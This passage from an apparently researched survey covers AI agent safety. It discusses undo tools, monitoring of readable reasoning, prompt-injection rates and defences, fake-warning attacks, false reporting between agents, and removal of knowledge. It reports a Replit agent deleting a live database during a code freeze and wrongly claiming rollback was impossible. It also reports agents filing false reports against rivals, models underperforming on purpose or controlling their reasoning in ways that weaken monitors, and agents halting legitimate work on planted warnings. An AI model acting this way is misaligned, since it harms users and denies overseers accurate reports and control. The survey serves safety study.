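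In one example from Peng and colleagues, a note wrongly lists a branch of the code as unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history, which the project's rules forbid. Their method, StateWise, looks for such notes before the agent acts. It changes or removes one note at a time to see which ones affect the plan, then checks those against the real system with read-only tools. If tools can't settle a question, such as what the developer wants, it asks the developer. It then corrects the notes and has the agent plan again, and the new plan goes through a separate check. In the example, the agent learns that the branch is protected and submits its change for review instead.

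With StateWise, the agent correctly handled 93.3% of the tasks with a false note and took no unsafe actions. Read access alone can't explain this result, because the method also includes questions and a final check. The agent also did better with StateWise and a false note than with correct notes and no StateWise, so the method must do more than fix the false note.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of letting an agent observe what happened. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent can't see whether the payment went through, it may charge the customer again. The researchers interrupted simulated tasks before, during or after a change to an outside system. The table shows how often agents using two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered on four tasks, counting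 only runs in which the agent could do the task without the interruption.

| Response to the failure | Failure before the change | Failure during the change | Failure after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Keep a local record of its own actions, then try again | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check the outside system, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

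Checking made no difference when nothing had changed yet, because the agent could safely try again. It helped most when the change had gone through without the agent knowing. The agent's own record was little use here, because it showed what the agent had requested, not what the other system had done. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main experiment, and four tasks are too few to show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

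Checking the system's state isn't always enough when a failure happens during a change. In the cloud task, the agent saw that a new service was already running, so it skipped the second deployment and moved the traffic across, and it recovered every time. In the code repository task, a leftover lock file blocked the work, and the method had no step for removing it. In the storage task, the check didn't detect the half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the data again.

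The outside system can also stop a repeated request from taking effect. Sah and colleagues had the agent attach a key to each request so that a server could recognise a repeat and ignore it. The commercial models recovered in 33.2% of runs across 12 tasks when only some servers did this, and in 97.2% when all of them did, with no duplicate actions.

Another option is a preview, or dry run, which shows what a command would change without changing it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a related check, in which a fixed program inspects each proposed action and the current state, and blocks the action if its target is invalid or ambiguous. For example, the program might block an edit to "the line containing *total*" in a file that has two such lines. It can't determine whether the edit is a good idea, and it sometimes blocks valid actions. These needless refusals are worth accepting to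 avoid permanent damage, because the agent can usually recover from them. When several people or agents share a workspace, a preview may be out of date by the time the edit is made, because someone else may have changed the file.

### Readable reasoning as evidence

A reasoning model writes text in ordinary language before it answers or acts. This text, called the *chain of thought*, helps the model solve hard problems, and a monitor, usually a second model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. If the monitor finds any, it can alert a person or block the action.

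Actions alone often leave an agent's intentions unclear. If an agent does badly on a piece of safety research, for example, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or underperformed on purpose, but its reasoning might. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Readable reasoning therefore makes an agent safer if someone reads it and can step in before the harm is permanent.

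In 2025 Korbak and colleagues argued that this opportunity is fragile because it depends on models continuing to write out the relevant part of their reasoning. A model might become able to do the same reasoning without writing it down, or to control what the text reveals.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning that leaves out information the monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, though it remained in a few tests.

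Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition maths problems to solve without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make Astra's figure too high.

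OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it all in lowercase. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. OpenAI treats the result as an early warning because a model that can control its reasoning might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI doesn't know why this ability grew so much, but it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly.

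Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning still catch a lot of misbehavior. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor with the full record detected every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't do so reliably. These results come mostly from tests where researchers told the model to misbehave or avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

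Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI identified these cases by judging the models' reasoning, which has become less informative. Astra still had fewer serious cases unless the monitor was less than about 47% (34/73) as likely to catch one of Astra's as one of Sol's. That seems unlikely for obvious actions such as deleting cloud data, but it is harder to rule out for subtle ones.

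A model that can solve harder problems without written reasoning is more useful, but it leaves monitors with less to read, which can weaken their ability to protect people. OpenAI plans to look into other methods, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. It has also committed not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways of showing that its models are well aligned.

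### The database deletion of July 2025

An undo tool can reduce harm even when nobody predicted the mistake. The common methods are backups, which are copies of the data, and transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. Returning a system to an earlier state is called a rollback.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". A preview would have given Lemkin a chance to stop the deletion, but nothing prevented the agent from acting without one.

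The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so it isn't clear how much the tool contributed. The data survived because Lemkin didn't take the agent's word. An operator should test what an undo tool can restore beforehand instead of asking the agent after an accident.

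Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which restricts what the agent can reach. It also improved rollback and worked on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases would probably have helped the most in this case, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on anyone noticing the mistake.

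Rollback can also remove work the user wants to keep. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's tool reverses everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits and any database changes, so undoing a mistake from a day ago may also undo the user's work since then.

### Can agents undo their own mistakes?

A more careful agent would reverse its own changes and leave everyone else's alone. The GPT-5.5 system card describes how OpenAI tested this, using long coding sessions that mixed the agent's changes with a simulated user's work. OpenAI also ran a separate test of whether models avoid accidentally destroying data. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

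| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Avoiding damage and repairing it seem to be separate skills. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions but almost never reverted its changes perfectly. OpenAI had trained its agents to revert their own changes while protecting the user's, which may explain much of GPT-5.5's improvement. If the scores are shares of test runs, as they appear to be, GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these difficult sessions, so an agent can do new damage while trying to undo its own changes.

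Later results are mixed. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tested whether an agent could finish a task without overwriting changes that researchers had planted in its workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5. On a stricter measure that also required the agent to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautious instructions and trained the caution into the model instead, so the small decline may be partly a result of giving the model more autonomy. OpenAI did not publish new reversion scores with these results.

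In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests for GPT-6 Astra, when neither model had a policy on asking for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of runs and Astra in 0.0%. With the policy, both rates were 0.0%. These rates don't measure whether agents can restore what they destroy.

None of OpenAI's tests compares the same agent with and without an undo tool, so they don't show how much harm such a tool prevents. UndoBench doesn't show this either. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints out of their main comparison because they could not take snapshots of remote cloud or payment services, and operators often can't either.

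Where snapshots are possible, they seem to work better than asking a model to write its own undo steps. *EvoUndo* (2026) compared the two on tasks that required undoing one change while keeping others. When the other changes affected a different part of the system, snapshots succeeded on all 300 tasks and the model's undo steps on 243. When the changes affected the same part, snapshots succeeded on 159 and the undo steps on 131. The undo steps never succeeded where snapshots failed. The experiment used data in a computer's memory, which is much easier to copy than a live service.

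An undo tool also has to be able to reverse everything the agent changed. Rewinding a chat to an earlier point removes messages from the agent's prompt but doesn't restore the files it edited. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that system checkpoints, saved after each step that changed files or processes, restored local data where rewinding the chat had failed.

It also describes a less visible leftover, the calculations about earlier text that the server running a model may keep to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations kept from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision they should not have affected, even though the text was gone. The problem probably arises mainly in long sessions where the server keeps this data from one turn to the next.

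### When the undo tool is itself dangerous

A tool that restores data often has the power to overwrite it, and some backup tools can delete the backups too. Let p be the chance that an agent makes a damaging mistake and D the harm it causes. Suppose someone notices in time with probability d, and the tool then reverses a share r of the harm. If the agent misuses the tool with probability u and causes harm W, giving it the tool lowers expected harm when

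p × d × r × D > u × W

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, each mistake causes 100 units of harm, and d and r are both 0.9. The tool then prevents an average of 0.81 units of harm per task. Suppose also that the agent misuses the tool in 0.1% of tasks. If the worst it can do is overwrite some recent work, causing 100 units of harm, misuse adds an average of 0.1 units per task. But if it can wipe out every backup, causing 1,000 units of harm, misuse adds an average of 1.0 units, and the agent is safer without the tool. An operator can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent restore from backups that it cannot delete.

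The formula also assumes that an undo tool doesn't increase p. An agent that expects it can undo anything might take more risks, and a person who expects the same might review the agent's work less carefully.

### Actions that nobody can take back

*GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for undo in AI agents, suggests that people could judge the results of an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving each step. This would save a lot of time, but it works only if they can reverse a result they don't like. They usually can if they have full control of a database or file system, but their options are much more limited with an email service like Gmail.

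Other services fall between the two. *NaSh* (2025) points out that a service might allow an undo only within a time limit, or might reverse an action without refunding the payment. It proposes that each service offer an undo command for each action where it can, and return the conditions for using that command with the action's result. An agent that needs several services could then see the earliest deadline for reversing the whole task. However, the agent would learn these conditions only after it had acted, and developers would first have to build the undo commands.

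An undo command can't help once a stranger has read a customer list. The company can replace a leaked password to limit further damage, but it can't make anyone forget a secret. For these actions, a tool that delays them is more useful. If an email is held for ten minutes before it is sent, for example, it is still easy to cancel. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that holding outgoing actions in a queue and checking them before they take effect reduced irreversible mistakes.

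Delays may matter more as agents get better at avoiding accidental deletion. In OpenAI's workplace tests without the approval policy, GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions, but it sometimes leaked data, and it sent unauthorised messages in 1.7% of the relevant runs. A backup would not have reversed the leaks or the messages.

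## Can an added safety ability be turned against the people it protects?

An attacker can turn a safety ability against the people it protects by faking the signal that sets it off. An agent that stops when it sees a warning may also stop at a fake one, and a system that acts on reports can punish an innocent person because of a false report. Search and reading tools have a similar weakness because the same tools that bring in text to correct a mistake can also bring in an attacker's instructions.

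### Fake warnings that stop an agent

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents legitimate work and planted a fake compliance warning in material they had to read. The official records still showed no restriction, so the right response was to do the work, after checking if necessary.

The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks in simulated workplaces, where an agent should act in one version of each task and hold back in the other. Xiao used 63 pairs that involved conflicting evidence or a risk that emerges partway through. In 12, the fake warning never appeared in the agent's tool results, which left 51. The table shows the share of these 51 tasks that each model completed without the fake warning but failed with it.

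| Model | Normal instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini was the hardest model to fool under normal instructions and the easiest under cautious ones, although it completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning under both. GPT-5.4's increase looks small partly because the cautious instructions also made it fail more of the tasks that had no warning. Among the tasks it could otherwise do, the fake warning stopped it about 31% of the time under normal instructions and 58% under cautious ones.

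The cautious instructions told the models to stop and ask the user at any sign of risk, so an agent that stopped at a fake warning was following instructions. In one run, DeepSeek found that the file's own records listed it as approved but still treated the warning as authoritative. A false stop may cause only a short delay if the user is available, but it could do real harm if the blocked action is protective, such as sending out a product recall.

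Wording can also keep an agent from stopping when it should. Xiao described the same legal hold on a document either as an explicit warning or as plain facts about a lawsuit. On seven tasks, DeepSeek always stopped when given the warning but never when given only the facts. In one run, it read the facts and then emailed the document to every employee. The other two models also stopped more often when given the warning, but those differences could be due to chance, and the difference for DeepSeek disappeared in a second set of tasks about publishing documents.

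### Checking a warning against the records

Xiao's remedy labels each record with how far the agent should trust its source. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent looks for confirmation in official records or in the content itself, and stops only if it finds some. The table shows how often agents completed tasks that contained a fake warning.

| Model | Documents: normal | Documents: cautious | Documents: checking | Publishing: normal | Publishing: cautious | Publishing: checking |
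|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% | 81% | 38% | 75% |

On the 15 document tasks, the checking rule recovered all the losses caused by the cautious instructions, but each model completed at most three more tasks than with the normal instructions. On the 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini completed slightly fewer with the checking rule than with the normal instructions.

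The rule depends on records that the attacker can't change. When Xiao forged only the trust label on the warning, agents stopped in 0% to 20% of the document tasks, about as often as with true labels. They stopped in 93% to 100% when Xiao also altered the official records. Stopping was then the correct response to the altered records, so checking them further would not have helped. In the publishing tasks, the forged label alone had more effect on Gemini, raising its rate of stopping from 25% to 38%.

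An agent that learns to discount warnings from strangers might also ignore a true one. Xiao tested this with files that contained confidential personal data and an untrusted note pointing out the data. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek leaked the data once with the checking rule and never under normal instructions, while GPT-5.4 leaked nothing either way. In seven publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's leaks rose from two to three with the rule, while DeepSeek's fell from three to two and Gemini's from four to one. There were too few runs to tell whether the rule makes leaks more or less likely, but six leaks in 21 publishing runs with the rule would be unacceptable in most workplaces.

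### False reports between competing agents

Nearly all the reports from Gomez's coding agents named a real defect, but those agents had nothing to gain from a false report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that could benefit from false reports. In one simulation, agents marketed products on social media and competed for users' votes. In another, chatbots competed to give the answer that users preferred, and in a third, agents fished a shared lake whose stock could collapse. All the agents had rules to follow, such as not making deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. At first, any report removed the reported agent from the competition.

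Half the agents were copies of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code. The other half had trained on good advice and secure code. Neither kind of training involved reporting, yet in the marketing and chatbot competitions, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were false. One bad agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report another agent because the other's product seemed to be "a direct competitor to mine". In both competitions, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

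In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic, since an agent that gets an overfisher removed protects its own future catch. But agents that had no bad training and were told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the system removed most of the agents within three rounds.

Competition alone doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because the well-trained agents faced the same rivals and mostly reported honestly. Bad training alone doesn't explain them either, given the fishing results. Nobody has put Gomez's models into such a competition, so their honesty on coding tasks is weak evidence of how they would treat a rival. Some of the reports counted as false may have been accurate, because the model that judged them missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breaking agents that a stronger judge found.

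### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways of handling reports. The table shows how well each method removed rule-breakers while sparing the rest, in the simulations with badly trained agents. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
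| The same, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents whose reports fail the check did worse than chance among the chatbots, because honest agents and the checker both sometimes make mistakes. But when the researchers told the bad agents to abuse the reporting tool, this rule did best in all three simulations. An operator who doesn't know how many reports are malicious would do better with growing penalties, which came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent.

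Under that system, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one rejected report halves its reputation, and it needs six confirmed reports to recover. After two rejected reports it needs 18. This makes it hard to hide lies among true reports, but it also means that an agent with one honest mistake can't trigger a check with its next report alone, even if that report is true.

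A reporter can also put money at stake. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a deposit that an agent loses if it files a malicious report, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a bounty that an agent receives only after an overseer verifies its report. Suppose a system used both, with bounty B and deposit d, and took the deposit whenever a report failed verification. An agent that cared only about the money and had probability p of being right would report when

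p > d/(B + d)

With a deposit three times the bounty, an agent would report a violation only if it was more than 75% sure. That discourages guesses, but the overseer would never hear from an agent that was 60% sure of a serious violation. The deposit also has to exceed what a liar expects to gain from removing a rival, which may be far more than the bounty.

### How a reading tool lets an attacker in

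When a user lets an agent read their email inbox, the agent also reads messages from strangers. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* to explain why prompt injection is a problem of authority. The stranger's message enters the same prompt as the user's request, so the agent may carry out an injected instruction with the user's permissions, which the stranger never had. Search tools carry the same risk because anyone can publish a web page.

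In the file-deletion example, reading files reduced harm only while the chance of a hijack stayed below about 8%. That chance is the probability that the material contains an attack multiplied by the probability that the attack works. Security tests measure only how often attacks work, so an operator also has to estimate how often the agent will meet one. If one web page in 100 contained an attack and 10% of attacks worked, the chance of a hijack would be 0.1% per page. An attacker who can write to a particular inbox can make it almost certain that the agent will meet an attack there, and can try many times.

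### How often do attacks succeed?

The newest models resist known attacks much better than their predecessors. OpenAI reports that 0.21% of the indirect injections in its internal tests succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% for the earlier model. The security company Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario against each model, and at least one attack succeeded in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

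The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different attacks, so these figures don't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without such safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

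Other benchmarks give less reassuring results, partly because they test different goals. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks with a fixed goal to attacks that aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed-goal attacks succeeded on the first try 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Opus 5. Attacks aiming for a nearby wrong result succeeded 13.7% and 3.4% of the time on the first try, and 32.4% and 7.5% within three tries. When the nearby result also had to be harmful, the first-try rates fell to 2.1% and 1.4%. A model can therefore ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the user's request and still let an attacker corrupt its answer.

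*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found much higher rates when models produced industrial compliance documents. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of attacks succeeded, and those meant to falsify the content worked best. *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average rate of 19.6% across many models and found that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

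### Defences and their limits

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate example attacks for this training, which probably explains part of Astra's improvement. But more examples don't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

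A filter can also screen what the agent reads, though it may block useful text too. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. For most uses, that filter would probably do more harm than good.

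Other defences keep untrusted text from gaining authority. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two from Microsoft. One isolates untrusted text from the rest of the model's input, and the other tracks how information flows through the agent and uses fixed rules to block injected instructions. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking, at every tool call, whether the user delegated authority for that action and whether the text that prompted it is allowed to trigger it. An agent could then summarise a stranger's email but not follow an instruction in it to send money.

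Such a check doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. However, it can't stop an attack that makes the summary wrong, because the user authorised a summary. More precise requests may help. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent's judgement and 13.9% when the user left the least.

### What makes a signal hard to forge?

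An agent relies on signals such as warnings, reports and retrieved documents instead of observing the risk directly. Whoever controls these signals can trigger the protection when there is no danger or suppress it when there is. Approval is vulnerable in the same way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, treated automated messages as permission to continue.

A made-up example shows how much depends on how hard a signal is to forge. Suppose an agent receives 100 warnings, of which one is genuine. Ignoring the genuine one causes 100 units of harm, and stopping for each fake one causes 5. The agent can check each warning against a record that confirms 90% of genuine warnings.

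| What the agent does | Harm from ignoring a genuine warning | Harm from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every warning | 0 | 495 | 495 |
| Ignores every warning | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, and 2% of fakes pass | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| Checks, and 50% of fakes pass | 10 | 247.5 | 257.5 |

Checking warnings is better than ignoring them all only if fewer than about 18% of fake warnings pass the check. An attacker can lower that limit by sending more fakes, since each one that passes adds to the harm.

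A signal is harder to forge if it comes from a source the attacker can't write to, or if several independent sources have to agree. But such sources are often slower and less complete. Someone outside a company who discovers a data leak will probably report it by ordinary email, long before the leak appears in an official record. A retail tool in Xiao's tests discarded any text outside its fixed fields, which blocked the fake warnings but would also block a real warning from a customer.

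Relying on one trusted record also makes that record a more valuable target. If different people kept a second record on a different system, an attacker would have to change both. The operator would then have to maintain two records and decide what the agent should do when they disagree.

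## Does removing knowledge or skills from a model make it safer?

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model makes it safer against people who want to misuse it, especially if anyone can download the model. But the same knowledge can help the model recognise harmful text, avoid mistakes or assist someone under attack, so removing it can also make people less safe.

### Four ways to restrict a model

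*Data filtering* removes text about a subject before training so that the model never learns it. *Unlearning* trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge, often by scrambling its internal activity on text about the subject while preserving it on other text. *Refusal training* leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests. A developer can also add a *classifier*, a separate system that looks for dangerous requests and blocks them or passes them to a weaker model.

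In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it. Refusal training and classifiers only suppress it, so a cleverly worded request may still get the information out. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, but it often returns. For this reason, *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) measures a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects after unlearning and again after further training.

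Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside bug hunters found no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the classifiers) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they caught most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, because Anthropic had deliberately made them broad.

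### The case for removing dangerous knowledge

Monotone risk is a sensible assumption about misuse, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon can ignore any knowledge that doesn't help, just as the network intruder in MulVAL can. The harm from a single attack could also outweigh the benefit of a great many useful answers.

The case for removing knowledge or skills is strongest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and a developer that publishes them can't take them back. Anyone can then run the model without a classifier or retrain it not to refuse.

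O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether the effects of filtering would survive such retraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep some of them from learning *dual-use* biology, which has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. For the strictest version, they deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. For a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it labeled harmless. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

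A model can score above chance on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without having it. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects.

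The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after training, which attackers can typically undo within several hundred steps. One such method, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

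O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suspect suitable text would be harder to obtain, since the hazardous-knowledge tests and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining to reach normal performance on medical text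 as a model whose medical knowledge had been removed after training, by unlearning.

### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

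O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand the paper.

A filter also has to find nearly all the relevant text. A model may even work out harmful information from harmless documents, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some capabilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles.

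A broader argument for leaving out abilities that a job doesn't need is that narrow systems are easier to control. A program that only predicts protein shapes is much easier to control than a highly skilled agent that works alone and can do almost anything. But a narrow system can't help with anything else, and dual-use knowledge by definition has harmless uses too.

### When toxic training data made a model easier to control

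Filtering seems to work less well on bad behaviour than on dangerous facts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the training data.

They then *steered* the models, which means shifting a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' replies to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

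| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Medium steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% toxic text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the model worse without steering but much better with it, likely because steering depends on the model having a clear internal representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately when the model had seen a lot of it.

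Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more of this damage to the model trained with toxic data than to the clean one. But weak steering of the model trained with toxic data gave less toxic replies than strong steering of the clean model, and did much less damage. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where weak steering reduced toxicity to 20.1 with the toxic data and 24.8 without it.

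The benefit also depended on the method of suppression. With fine-tuning on example answers, adding 10% toxic data lowered toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6. With DPO, a method that trains on preferences between answers, the same addition lowered it from 38.9 to 27.5. Li and colleagues also tried 200 automated attacks meant to force harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of the attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the model with toxic data, a difference that could be due to chance.

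Toxic data helps only if the suppression stays in place. Suppose a model is weakly steered in a share s of its uses and unsteered in the rest. By the figures in the table, adding the toxic data lowers average toxicity when

20.0 × s > 8.1 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 29%. A company that runs its own model can easily meet that condition. A developer that publishes the weights can't be sure of it, because users can switch the steering off.

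These results don't necessarily conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special facts. A model can be insulting without training on 4chan, but it is unlikely to guess a laboratory protocol. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers rewrite some harmful text to explain the harm.

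### Would a filtered model recognise a dangerous request?

A model without knowledge of a hazard might fail to recognize a hazardous request. No one seems to have tested this directly by comparing otherwise identical models with and without knowledge of real hazards. The closest experiment, by Rathi and Radford, again uses medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while refusing hardly any more of the other questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So removing knowledge of a subject doesn't have to make a model worse at refusing questions about it, though removing whole documents can.

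Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but it may not be enough to distinguish between topics within one. In a separate test, classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal activity were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A model without virology might therefore refuse a nurse's question about storing vaccines along with a question about making a virus more contagious.

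Removing knowledge can also cause mistakes. Before the refusal training, some filtered models confidently gave nonsensical answers to health questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Developers who remove knowledge should therefore also train the model to decline questions on that subject. Even then, a model that doesn't know which cleaning products react dangerously can't warn someone who is about to mix them.

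### When safeguards block the defenders

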